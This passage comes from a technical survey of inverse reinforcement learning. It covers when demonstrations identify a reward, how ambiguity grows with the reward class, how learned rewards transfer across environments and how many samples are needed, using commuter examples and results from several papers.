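If the observer has the right demonstrator model, all three demonstrators provide enough information to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the observer watched them. This should reassure anyone who only wants a machine to do the same job in the same place.

Ranking all policies, including bad ones, is more demanding than identifying the best one. Reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to preserve the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Both noisy demonstrators therefore reveal the full ranking, but an optimal demonstrator generally doesn't, except in a world with one state and two actions.

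For example, if only the commuter's reward for leaving Work changed, from 1 to −3.1, the best policy would still be to go to Work and stay, so an optimal commuter would behave exactly as before. But switching at every step, starting from Home, would be worth −14.7 instead of 4.74, while staying at Home forever would still be worth 0. An algorithm choosing between these two policies would therefore pick switching under the old reward and staying at Home under the new one. The Boltzmann commuter with β = 1 would reveal the change by leaving Work less than 1% of the time instead of 29%.

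Skalse and Abate also measure how far apart two rewards are. They remove the effects of shaping and redistribution, scale both rewards to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 if one is the negative of the other. They prove that if the distance is small, optimising the wrong reward loses little relative to the range of possible values, and that if it is large, some change of policy made to optimise the wrong reward would lose a lot.

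All rewards compatible with a given noisy demonstrator are at distance 0 from each other. For the optimal commuter in the Home and Work world, applying the definition gives distances of up to 0.87 between compatible rewards. So two rewards can have the same best policy but rank the other policies in almost opposite order.

### When the noise level is unknown

These results assume that the observer knows α or β. Otherwise, the observer also can't determine the scale of the reward, because doubling α and v in the maximum-causal-entropy formula doubles the reward and leaves the policy unchanged.

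Skalse and Abate prove that assuming the wrong noise level only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number, even if the true noise level depends on what the person wants. This does not change the ranking of policies, so an observer with the wrong α or β can still compute the best one.

The scale does matter when a reward of known size is added. Suppose someone offers the commuter a bonus worth 1 for each step at Home. If α is 1 and Work is worth 1 more, the bonus makes the two places equally attractive, and the commuter chooses each half the time. If α is 2 and Work is worth 2 more, the commuter still chooses Work 61% of the time. Without the scale, an observer also cannot compare people. Two commuters who both choose Work 71% of the time may care about it to very different degrees, so the observer could not decide fairly which of them should get the last seat on the train.

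### Counting the undetermined dimensions

The counts below show how the ambiguity grows with the reward class. They are calculated from the theorems, not taken from published results. The world has 10 states and 4 actions, and every action can lead from any state to any other. The demonstrator is noisy, with a known noise level, and its policy contains 30 free numbers, three for each state.

| What the reward depends on | Entries in the reward | Free numbers in the policy | Undetermined dimensions |
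|---|---|---|---|
| State | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| State and action | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| State, action and next state | 400 | 30 | 370 |
| The last two state-action pairs | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |

If the reward depends only on the state and the rank condition holds, the policy determines the reward up to an added constant. Nine numbers from the policy determine the differences between the states' rewards, and the observer can use the other 21 to test whether the reward depends only on the state. Most policies fail this test because no reward on states alone produces them. Cao and colleagues suggest that the observer could then choose the v that comes closest to solving the equations, which gives a reward that depends on actions as little as possible in a least-squares sense.

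When the reward depends only on the state and action, one number per state remains undetermined. Averaged over next states, the shaping term is v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ], which also depends only on the state and action, so restricting rewards to this smaller class does not reduce the ambiguity.

If the reward also depends on the next state, each of the 40 state-action pairs has 10 reward values, one for each next state, and the policy depends only on their average. Nine dimensions per pair are therefore undetermined, or 360 in total. Shaping adds another 10, so 370 of the 400 dimensions (92.5%) are undetermined.

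The last row covers someone whose enjoyment of a place depends on where they were before and what they did there. Adding the previous state and action to the current state gives 40 × 10 = 400 larger states, each with four actions, so the reward has 1,600 entries. The policy can also depend on the previous pair, so it has 400 × 3 = 1,200 free numbers. This leaves 400 dimensions of the reward undetermined, one per larger state. Adding another previous state-action pair multiplies these counts by 40, giving 64,000 reward entries and 16,000 undetermined dimensions.

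The number of entries alone therefore doesn't determine how ambiguous the reward is. A reward with memory has four times as many entries as one that depends on the next state, but only a quarter of its dimensions remain undetermined, because the demonstrator can respond to the past when choosing an action but not to a next state that hasn't happened yet. With memory, though, the observer has to learn 1,200 probabilities instead of 30.

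The count changes again if the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the state and action. The possible rewards then form a d-dimensional subspace of the 40-dimensional space of reward tables, and the changes that don't affect the policy form a 10-dimensional subspace. Two subspaces in general position share more than the zero vector only if their dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. In three dimensions, for example, a line and a plane through the origin usually meet only at the origin, but two planes through the origin always share a line. The overlap here has d + 10 − 40 = d − 30 dimensions if d is above 30, and otherwise contains only zero.

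| Features | Undetermined dimensions |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 |
| 31 | 1 |
| 35 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 |

The threshold of 30 is how many free numbers the policy has. It stays the same if the features can also depend on the next state, since d + 370 − 400 is again d − 30. In a city with a million places and four actions, the same calculation gives a threshold of three million features. With unlimited data, even a very flexible reward can therefore be fully determined if it has fewer parameters than the policy has free numbers.

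"General position" rules out some natural choices of features. If the features are indicators for the 10 places, their sum is constant, and adding a constant to the reward never changes the policy, so one dimension remains undetermined even with only 10 features. In the Home and Work world, where the policy has two free numbers, the features "at Work" and "makes a trip" are fully determined, and the observer correctly finds that Work is worth 1 and trips are worth 0. Adding "at Home" as a third feature leaves one dimension undetermined, because the observer can no longer tell whether Work is good or Home is bad.

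The features make up for information missing from the behaviour by assuming that the person cares only about the listed features. With 12 features, 18 of the policy's 30 numbers are left over to test that assumption. If the person cares about something else, probably no choice of weights will fit the policy exactly. With more than 30 features, some choice of weights fits almost any policy, so the assumption can no longer be tested, and the reward becomes ambiguous at about the same point.

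For an exactly optimal demonstrator, reducing the number of features doesn't help in the same way. If no actions are tied, slightly changing any of the weights leaves the best policy unchanged. Each weight therefore remains undetermined within some range, even if there is only one.

### Where the demonstrator never goes

The counts assume that the demonstrator can reach every state. If it can't, the observer learns nothing from its trajectories about the policy in the unreachable states, and every reward there is undetermined. If only 8 of the 10 states are reachable, the observer learns 24 numbers instead of 30, so a reward on states and actions has 16 undetermined dimensions. Eight come from shaping in the reachable states, and the other eight are the rewards for four actions in each of the two unreachable states.

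An optimal demonstrator also avoids some places it could reach. Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those places can vary greatly, as long as the rewards for going there compensate. Suppose the commuter can also go directly to the Café from Home or Work, but always goes to Work and stays. Being at the Café might be worth 100 per step, which comes to 1,000 in total. The trip there would then have to be worth less than −891 from Home and less than −890 from Work, or the commuter would go. The observer cannot tell whether the commuter would love being at the Café but hates the trip, or just dislikes the Café.

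A noisy commuter would sometimes end up at the Café, and their choices there would narrow down the possible rewards. Shaping would still allow a pleasant Café with an unpleasant journey, but a single free number would determine both. A more pleasant Café would require a worse journey, and the Café's reward would determine exactly how much worse, instead of only setting a minimum.

In the 2026 paper that gives their estimation rates, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also extended the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, such as positions and speeds. They assume a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator and a fixed horizon. With infinitely many states, the free number per state becomes a free function of the state, and counting dimensions no longer measures the ambiguity of unrestricted rewards.

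It still works when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that two sets of weights lead to the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in a particular subspace. This subspace is the same whatever the true weights are, so it depends on the environment and the features, not on the demonstrator. Their formulas show that it contains the changes in weights that, taken as a reward by themselves, make every available choice equally good wherever the demonstrator can go. Such a reward has the form v_t(s) − E[ v_{t+1}(s′) ], which is a shaping term whose potential can change over time.

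They also show that the regions a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator has no chance of visiting depend only on the environment, not on its reward. For an optimal demonstrator, these regions also depend on its reward.

In a continuous world, even a point in the middle of the demonstrator's usual route can have zero probability. A noisy driver, for example, has zero probability of choosing a speed of exactly 50 km/h. The data therefore fit a reward that is correct except at exactly 50, where it is a million. Another noisy driver with this reward would drive normally, but a planner that maximised it exactly would always choose 50. Assuming a continuous reward rules out such spikes, but not errors across a region the demonstrator never enters.

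## From 2021: combining several environments and using the reward in a new one

All the rewards that fit a noisy demonstrator rank policies the same way, but only in the environment where the observer watched the demonstrator. One of the shaped rewards for the noisy commuter gives 9 for switching at Home, −9 for switching at Work and 0 for staying in either place. In the original Home and Work world, it leads to the same behaviour as the true reward of 1 per step at Work. Now suppose the two actions swap effects at Home but not at Work, so that at Home "stay" takes the commuter to Work and "switch" keeps them at Home.

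Under the true reward, the best policy is still to get to Work and remain there, which now means pressing "stay" everywhere. Under the shaped reward, pressing "switch" at Home gives 9 at every step, for a discounted total of 90. Leaving Work gives −9 and then 0.9 × 90 = 81, for a total of 72, while remaining at Work forever gives 0. An agent that maximises the shaped reward therefore leaves Work and presses "switch" at Home forever. Under the true reward, this policy has a value of 0 from Home and 1 from Work, compared with 9 and 10 for the best policy.

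This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem that shaping is safe in every environment. In the theorem, the 9 applies to the move from Home to Work, however the agent makes it. The observer's table has no entry for the next state, so the observer assigns the 9 to the "switch" button.

### What a second environment adds

In one environment, every compatible reward on states and actions differs from the true one by a term v(s) − γE[v(s′)], for some function v. If the observer also watches someone with the same reward in a second environment, the difference must take this form there too, with some function w. A reward that fits both sets of behaviour therefore needs

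v(s) − γ₁E₁[v(s′)] = w(s) − γ₂E₂[w(s′)] for every state and action,

where the subscripts mark the two environments' discount factors and transitions. The remaining ambiguity is the intersection of the two original ones. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to a constant if this equation holds only when v or w is constant.

The original and swapped versions of the Home and Work world pass this test. The table lists both sides of the equation, with H for Home and W for Work.

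| Place and button | Original world | Home actions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Home, "stay" | 0.1v(H) | w(H) − 0.9w(W) |
| Home, "switch" | v(H) − 0.9v(W) | 0.1w(H) |
| Work, "stay" | 0.1v(W) | 0.1w(W) |
| Work, "switch" | v(W) − 0.9v(H) | w(W) − 0.9w(H) |

The two rows for Work make w equal to v in both places. The top row then becomes 0.1v(H) = v(H) − 0.9v(W), so v(H) = v(W), and only a constant remains. This is because the true and shaped rewards lead to different behaviour in the swapped world. The noisy commuter presses "stay" at Home 71% of the time with the true reward, but would almost never press it with the shaped reward.

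Changing the discount factor can have the same effect without any rewiring. If the commuter's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the true reward predicts the right action 62% of the time in either place, whereas the shaped reward predicts it 99% of the time.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned Cao and colleagues' condition into one that a computer can check. They write the equation in matrix form, with T¹ₐ and T²ₐ for the transition matrices of action a, and stack the blocks for all the actions:

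rank of the stacked blocks [ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ] = 2|S| − 1.

The unknowns are the 2|S| values of v and w. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. The constant is the only ambiguity if and only if the rank equals 2|S| − 1. When the environments differ only in their discount factor, this condition reduces to the one for identifying a state-only reward from a single environment.

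Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and all 100 had the required rank of 35. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-square grid, one where the agent's moves went astray at random 40% of the time and one where they did so 20% of the time.

### Why a third environment can need less

Some rewards stay ambiguous however many environments the observer uses. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the commuter can't influence. A commuter who loves sunshine gets extra reward on sunny days whatever they do, so they behave exactly like one who doesn't care about it. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward when the state contains a variable like this, even if the weather differs between environments. The ambiguity is harmless as long as nobody can choose the weather, but it would matter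 if the commuter could move to a sunnier city.

To predict behaviour in a particular third environment, the observer therefore only needs the remaining ambiguity in the reward not to affect behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues test this by adding the third environment's equations, which have |S| new unknowns, to the matrix. If the rank rises by exactly |S|, watching an expert in the third environment would reveal nothing new about the reward, so every reward that fits the first two experts gives the right behaviour there. If the rank rises by more, at least one of these rewards gives the wrong behaviour.

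Rolland and colleagues tried this on a grid with 400 states, where a random wind pushes the agent and the state includes the wind's direction. Each expert had a different distribution of winds, and adding more than four experts made no difference. The learned reward was still wrong, but planning with it gave the right policy under a new distribution of winds. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

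In an economic model, a firm chooses how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level it can't control. With 20 values of each, there are 400 states, so identification needs a rank of 799. Two environments that differed in how much productivity fluctuated gave a rank of 552. This left 248 dimensions of the reward undetermined (800 − 552), but the data were enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment with much larger fluctuations. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same two environments determined all three weights exactly.

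The requirement is much stricter if the reward has to work after any small change to the transitions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the observer must then know the reward up to a constant. Their theorem covers any "full-dimensional" set of environments, meaning one where every transition probability can vary a little, as long as the probabilities still add to one.

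An error in the reward that is harmless throughout such a set must be a constant. In each environment, a harmless error has the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)], where v(s) is the amount it adds to the value of every policy from s. If the transitions for one state-action pair change slightly, policies that avoid this pair keep the same values, so v doesn't change, and E[v(s′)] for the altered pair can't change either. This can hold for every small alteration only if v is the same in all states, which makes the error constant. The argument doesn't apply to the weather, because it stays beyond the agent's control in all the environments that Rolland and colleagues consider.

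Limits on behaviour are another source of error. Suppose a noisy commuter is allowed only a certain number of train trips a month on average. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this commuter behaves like someone who has no limit but incurs a fixed penalty for each trip. An observer who doesn't know about the limit would conclude that the commuter dislikes trains, and would mispredict the commuter's behaviour if the limit rose. Even an observer who knows the limit may be unable to separate the penalty from real dislike.

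### When the rank condition holds but the reward is backwards

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly inference can fail when the observer has only demonstrations. Their example has two states, which we again call Home and Work, and a true reward of 1 per step at Work. In one environment, the commuter ends up at Home 75% of the time whatever they do. In the other, they end up at Work 75% of the time, except that one action at Home raises the chance of staying there by β.

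For any β above zero, the rank condition holds, and exact policies would identify the reward up to a constant. But the negative of the true reward, −1 per step at Work, fits the first environment perfectly, because no action matters there, and its error in the second shrinks to zero as β does. If β is 0.01, the commuter chooses the special action 49.8% of the time, and would choose it 50.2% of the time with the reversed reward. The observer would need to see roughly 130,000 choices at Home to tell these apart with 95% confidence, but only a few dozen if β were 0.5.

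In a third environment where the actions matter more, an agent with the reversed reward falls about 4.81 short of the best possible value, including the bonus for randomness. In the original Home and Work world, an agent that maximised the reversed reward would go Home and stay there, earning nothing after its last step at Work.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour address this by measuring how much the environments differ, not only whether they do. In each environment, the changes in reward that leave behaviour unchanged form a subspace. Two such subspaces always share the direction of constant rewards, so the smallest angle between them is zero. The rank condition holds exactly when the next smallest angle, θ₂, is above zero.

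Limited data places the reward close to each subspace, once we shift the subspaces to pass through the true reward. In a picture with two lines, the reward lies in the overlap of two strips. If the lines cross at a wide angle, the overlap is small. If they are almost parallel, it is long and thin, and the ends are far from the truth. When both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, its policy in any new environment loses at most

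ε̂ / (c · sin²(θ₂/2)),

where c depends on the problem but not on the angle. Reducing θ₂ from 60° to 6° makes this bound about 91 times larger. The guaranteed number of demonstrations per expert grows as 1/ε̂², so keeping the same guarantee takes about 8,300 times as many.

The constant makes these guarantees very loose. For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator with α = 1, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound contains a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present the bound as a sufficient condition for the worst case and leave open whether it can be improved. Their experiments do support the role of the angle. Two experts moved around a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, and the observer had between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. When stronger winds made the two environments more different, the learned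 rewards worked better both in a south wind and in a windless grid with rearranged controls.

### Small changes and extreme rewards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments close enough to the original. Skalse and Abate appear to prove the opposite. They show that after any change in the transitions, however small, some pairs of rewards compatible with the same demonstrator rank policies in opposite order, which is a distance of 1 on their scale.

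The difference arises because Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on the next state and put no limit on its size. Suppose a train gets the commuter to Work 99% of the time. Adding k to the reward for arriving and subtracting 99k from the reward for failing to arrive leaves the average reward unchanged, since 0.99k − 0.01 × 99k = 0. If the train's reliability drops to 98%, the same change shifts the average by 0.98k − 0.02 × 99k = −k. The commuter then refuses to set off if k is large and positive, but is very eager to go if k is large and negative.

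If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, k can't exceed about 0.02 and the damage is small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and let them depend only on the state and action. So a small change in the environment is dangerous only if the observer considers it plausible that someone has very large, finely balanced rewards for rare outcomes.

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for changes in the discount factor, as long as the actions have some effect on the next state. Suppose the commuter can go to Work directly or through the Café. If we add 0.9X to the reward for going from Home to the Café and subtract X from the reward for going from the Café to Work, the two changes cancel out at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.8, they add 0.9X − 0.8X = 0.1X to the discounted return of the detour, which is 100 if X is 1,000.

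### More environments for richer rewards

The table shows how many environments different reward classes need. We calculated these counts from the theorems; they do not appear in the papers. The table uses the earlier world with 10 states and 4 actions, again with noisy demonstrators. The environments share a discount factor but otherwise differ without any special pattern.

| What the reward depends on | Undetermined dimensions with one environment | With two | With any number | Environments needed to get there |
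|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State and action | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| State, action and next state | 370 | 340 | 10 | At least 13 |
| The last two state-action pairs | 400 | 370 | 40 | At least 13 |

For rewards on states and actions, two environments can be enough however many states there are, because the equation above has |S| × |A| rows and only 2|S| unknowns. Rewards that also depend on the next state are much harder to recover, because each environment gives only 30 numbers and the reward has 400 entries. The 10 dimensions that always remain undetermined are shaping terms, which are harmless in every environment with the same discount factor.

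Memory causes a similar problem, even though one environment determined three quarters of a reward that depends on it. An agent that remembers the last state and action can be rewarded for the move that led to its current state, which is equivalent to a reward for the next state received one step late. A second environment therefore removes only 30 of the 400 undetermined dimensions. The 40 that always remain concern timing, since the observer can't distinguish a reward of 0.9 now from a reward of 1 at the next step. They too are harmless unless the discount factor changes.

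In a city with a million places and four actions, two environments could identify a reward on states and actions up to a constant. A reward that depends on next states would need at least 1.3 million environments if every action could lead anywhere. If each action had only two possible outcomes, such as a train that arrives or breaks down, three environments could be enough. Features help as before. For a reward that depends on next states in the 10-state world, each extra environment lets the observer determine about 30 more feature weights.

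### Averaging the compatible rewards

Often the observer can learn from only one environment but must choose a policy for another. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they handle the remaining ambiguity in the reward. Some pick any compatible reward, which may not be the right one. Others choose the policy with the smallest loss under the least favourable reward, which can be too cautious and is hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss.

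The loss under a given reward is the best achievable value minus the value of the chosen policy. The choice of policy doesn't affect the best achievable value, and the policy's value is linear in the reward. Planning with the average reward, or centroid, therefore minimises the average loss.

The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely can make some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen anything. They instead bound the value function and the advantages, which measure how much better or worse each action is than the policy's average. With these bounds, all deterministic policies get equal weight under exact optimality. Under the two noisy models, the same holds for all policies whose action probabilities all exceed a chosen minimum.

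The centroid then has a simple formula, because every compatible reward has the form g(s, a) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], and positive and negative values of v cancel in the average. For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, the centroid is proportional to log π(a | s), which is the empty reward again. For an optimal demonstrator, it is 1 for the action taken in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there.

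If someone swaps the Home actions, both centroids fail as the empty reward did in the rewired world, because the agent keeps pressing "switch" at Home. Lazzati and Metelli saw similar behaviour in a 10-by-10 grid where they reversed the effect of every arrow. Agents that planned with the centroid tended to repeat the expert's arrows instead of heading for the same squares. That would be right for someone who enjoys the actions themselves, but most commuters would rather get to Work, and averaging rewards can't determine which of these the expert prefers.

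Lazzati and Metelli also bound how many demonstrations are needed to estimate the centroid, although estimating it doesn't identify which compatible reward is the true one. Suppose there are 100 states, and each state the expert can visit appears in at least 5% of demonstrations. For an optimal expert, about 150 demonstrations are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% confidence. For a maximum-causal-entropy expert with four actions, each with a probability of at least 10%, the bound is about 34 million demonstrations for an error of 0.1. The second bound is much larger because a noisy expert's action probabilities have to be estimated, whereas an optimal expert's action needs to be seen only once in each state.

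### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Economists deal with the ambiguity by fixing the payoff of a reference action. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and study how estimation errors carry over to the new environment. They use demonstrations from a source environment and transitions without expert behaviour from the new one. If the reference payoff is wrong, as it is when "stay" is given a payoff of zero in the commuter's case, more accurate estimation doesn't correct the resulting error.

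The obvious method estimates the reward first and then plans with it. In the version Hao and colleagues study, the learner finds the reward by solving a Bellman equation in the source environment, so any error in the solution carries directly into the reward for the target environment. Their coupled method corrects for this error by solving the source and target equations together.

A one-state example shows how the correction works. Suppose the source equation is q = 1 + 0.9q, whose solution is 10, but the fitted value is 8. The right-hand side is then 1 + 7.2 = 8.2, which is 0.2 more than the fitted value. Dividing this gap by 1 − 0.9 gives 2, and adding 2 to the fitted value gives the correct 10. The correction works for any fitted value, but it can't fix errors in the estimated transitions because it uses those transitions. Hao and colleagues prove that coupling removes the main effect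 of errors in solving the source equation, while errors from estimating the transitions remain under both methods.

They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations, using "no treatment" as the reference action. The target environment differed from the source in its patient dynamics, discount factor and noise level. The learner had 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target, each 20 steps long. The table shows averages over 10 datasets with 10 training runs each, at the lowest noise level.

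| Measure in the target environment | Reward first, then planning | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the values of actions | 5.41 | 3.17 |
| Squared error in the values of states | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| Loss of the resulting policy | 0.171 | 0.168 |

Coupling reduced the error in the state values by 92% but the policy's loss by only about 2%. A second coupled version started from the two-stage solution and learned a correction. Its loss was also 0.168, even though its squared error in the source reward was 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the main coupled version and 5.6 for the two-stage method.

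## From 2021: samples needed to learn every compatible reward in small finite problems

Averaging the compatible rewards or fixing a reference payoff reduces the whole set to a single reward. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) instead tried to estimate the whole feasible reward set, meaning all rewards under which an exactly optimal expert's policy is optimal. Anyone who needs a single reward can then pick one by whatever rule they like. The observer doesn't know the transition probabilities, but can try any action in any state and ask what the expert would do there.

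As before, every reward in the set has the form g(s, a) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)], so for fixed g and v, an error in the estimated transitions affects the reward only through E[v(s′)]. Suppose the train gets the commuter to Work 90% of the time, the observer estimates 80%, and v is 10 higher at Work than at Home. With γ = 0.9, the estimated reward for taking the train is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 too high.

### How far an estimated set is from the true one

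Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the error with the Hausdorff distance. For every reward in the true set R, take the distance to the closest reward in the estimated set R̂, and do the same in the other direction. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these numbers:

D(R, R̂) = max{ sup_{r in R} inf_{r̂ in R̂} d(r, r̂), sup_{r̂ in R̂} inf_{r in R} d(r, r̂) }.

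Here d(r, r̂) is the largest difference between matching entries of the two rewards. Without the second direction, an observer could answer "all rewards" and score perfectly, because that answer contains every true reward.

The 2021 guarantee was weaker. It applied to one true reward and one estimated reward, both fixed in advance, and ensured only that each had a close counterpart in the other set. A number of samples proportional to the number of states is enough for this. The Hausdorff distance covers all rewards at once, including the one for which the estimated transitions are worst, so the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of states.

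To see why, suppose an action leads to each of 100 places with equal probability, and the observer has tried it 10,000 times. Each estimated probability is off by roughly 0.001. If v is 10 in half the places and −10 in the others, in a pattern unrelated to these errors, the errors mostly cancel and the expected value of v is off by about 0.1. But the set also contains rewards whose v is 10 wherever the estimated probability is too high and −10 wherever it is too low. For those rewards, the errors add up to about 0.8, and reducing that to 0.1 takes around 60 times as many samples.

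### The bound and its factors

The 2023 result applies to a process with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and both rewards and transition probabilities may change from step to step. To get within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ, any algorithm needs, on some problems, at least on the order of

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

samples. A very plain algorithm achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. It tries every action in every state at every step equally often, and stops when its own error bound falls below ε.

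SA and one of the three factors of H come from the S × A × H combinations of state, action and step, each of which has its own transition probabilities to learn. An error in these probabilities is multiplied by the value of the remaining steps, which can be as large as H, so the probabilities must be accurate to about ε/H. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so this accuracy requires H²/ε² samples. The last factor, log(1/δ) + S, comes from estimating a distribution over S next states well enough for every possible v.

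The proof that this many samples are necessary uses two kinds of hard problem. In one, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except one unknown action, which reaches the good state slightly more often. The expert doesn't take that action, so a compatible reward must offset this advantage, and the observer has to find out which action it is. This gives the log(1/δ) term. In the other, the expert's action leads to about S states with equal probability, and each alternative action makes half of them slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely. The observer needs about S bits to identify the pattern for one action, and each sample provides only on the order of (ε/H)² bits. Repeating these problems across states and steps gives the full bound.

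For H = 10, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and the log(1/δ) term, the rate gives:

| States | Combinations of state, action and step | Samples for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 100,000 | 40 million |
| 100 | 4,000 | 1 million | 4 billion |

Ten times as many states therefore require a hundred times as many samples. At 99% confidence, the log(1/δ) term adds 18 million to the first total and 184 million to the second, which lowers the ratio to about 72. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the observer can pool samples across steps, which removes one factor of H.

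The constants are far from settled. The lower bound is proved only for horizons of at least 12. With H = 12, 100 states and 99% confidence, it shows that about 1.5 million samples are necessary, while the algorithm's guarantee requires about 620 billion. The rates are therefore a much better guide to how the number of samples grows than to how many a particular problem needs. The growth alone rules out this approach for a city with a million places, and Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) point out in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that none of the earlier algorithms for estimating the set scale to large state spaces.

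### Almost all of the samples go to the dynamics

The bound above assumes that the observer already knows the expert's policy, so it counts only samples of the dynamics. Learning the policy takes very few extra samples if the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. One question per state and step is then enough. With 10 steps, that is 100 questions for 10 states and 1,000 for 100 states.

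An expert who alternates between equally good actions takes longer to learn, because the observer has to see each of those actions at least once, though not learn how often the expert takes it. If the expert takes each one at least 10% of the time, Metelli and colleagues' guarantee for 10 states requires about 21,000 observations of the expert, still a tiny fraction of the total.

No finite number of samples is always enough if the expert may take some actions arbitrarily rarely. An action the expert takes even once in a million visits to a state must be exactly as good as the usual one, but an observer who has never seen it would accept a reward of 1 for the usual action and −1 for the rare one. The closest reward that makes the two actions equally good gives both 0, so the estimated set of rewards is off by 1 until the observer sees the rare action.

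More samples make the estimate of the set more accurate but don't make the set smaller, so anyone using the result still has to choose a reward. Metelli and colleagues compared several ways of choosing one from the estimated set in 200 randomly generated environments. Picking at random improved with more data, but its error approached zero more slowly than that of established rules such as maximum entropy. Their theory for using the reward in a second environment also assumes that every reward that fits the first environment fits the second. Swapping the actions at Home breaks this assumption.

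### Restricting the rewards can make the set harder to estimate

The 2023 bound covers the largest reward class that its setting allows, in which a reward can have a separate value for every state, action and step. Metelli and colleagues show that learning a smaller class can take more data, because a tiny error in the estimated transitions can completely change which rewards in that class fit.

Suppose a commuter at Home can take a train that reaches Work 50.1% of the time or a tram that reaches it 50% of the time, and stays at Home if the trip fails. The commuter takes the train, so if rewards depend only on places, Work must be at least as good as Home. But an observer who estimates the train's chance at 49.9% concludes that Home must be at least as good as Work. If the true reward is 1 at Work and −1 at Home, the closest reward compatible with this estimate is 0 at both, a distance of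 1. The distance stays at 1 however close the train's true chance is to 50%, as long as the estimate falls on the other side of 50%.

If the reward can also depend on the action, the observer can keep 1 for Work and −1 for Home and add a bonus of 0.002 for taking the train. With such rewards, a small change to the reward can always make up for a small error in the dynamics. Metelli and colleagues found the same kind of jump when the reward has to stay the same at every step, and when every action the expert avoids has to be worse by some minimum amount.

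Restrictions like these removed most of the ambiguity when the dynamics were known. With estimated dynamics, they also remove the general guarantee, unless a further assumption keeps the problem away from such borderline cases.

### Finding one reward that works

Komanduru and Honorio made an assumption of this kind in 2019. They wanted to find only one reward that makes the expert's policy optimal, and they considered only rewards that depend on the state alone. Their condition, β-strict separability, holds if some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 makes every other action worse than the expert's by at least β. The learner chooses the reward with the smallest sum of absolute values for which every estimated gap between the expert's action and another action is at least 1. If the problem is β-strictly separable and the estimation errors are at most β/2, this reward is guaranteed to make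 the expert's policy optimal under the true transitions.

For n states and k actions, the sufficient number of samples grows as n² log(nk)/β². The n² factor arises because small errors in the transition probabilities can add up across n possible next states. The published version of the paper replaces n with the largest number of next states that any action can lead to.

β can be as large as 1 for the optimal commuter who goes to Work and stays. With the unreliable trains, which reach Work 51% or 49% of the time depending on the commuter's choice, β is at most 0.02 and the bound is 2,500 times larger. No positive β exists for a commuter who switches every time.

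The n² factor also understates how fast the bound grows with the number of states, n. The theorem assumes that the starting state leads to each state in one step with probability at least α, and the bound is proportional to 1/α. Since α can't be more than 1/n, the bound grows at least as fast as n³ log(nk).

Two years later, in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) constructed n problems with two actions each. The expert always takes the first action, which works the same way in every problem. The second action works differently in each, and a reward designed for one problem fails in all the others. With fewer than on the order of n log n observations, any learner picks the wrong problem at least half the time.

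In this construction, β shrinks as n grows, and is only about 0.0007 with 100 states. With this β, the 2019 bound grows as n⁵ log n instead of n² log n, so its gap from n log n is much wider for these problems.

A simulation with 7 states, 7 actions and β ≈ 0.0032 supports the lower bound, which is about 370 samples for these values. With close to that many samples, each of the five methods that Komanduru and Honorio tested succeeded less than half the time.

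### Recorded data, exploration and the comparison with ordinary learning

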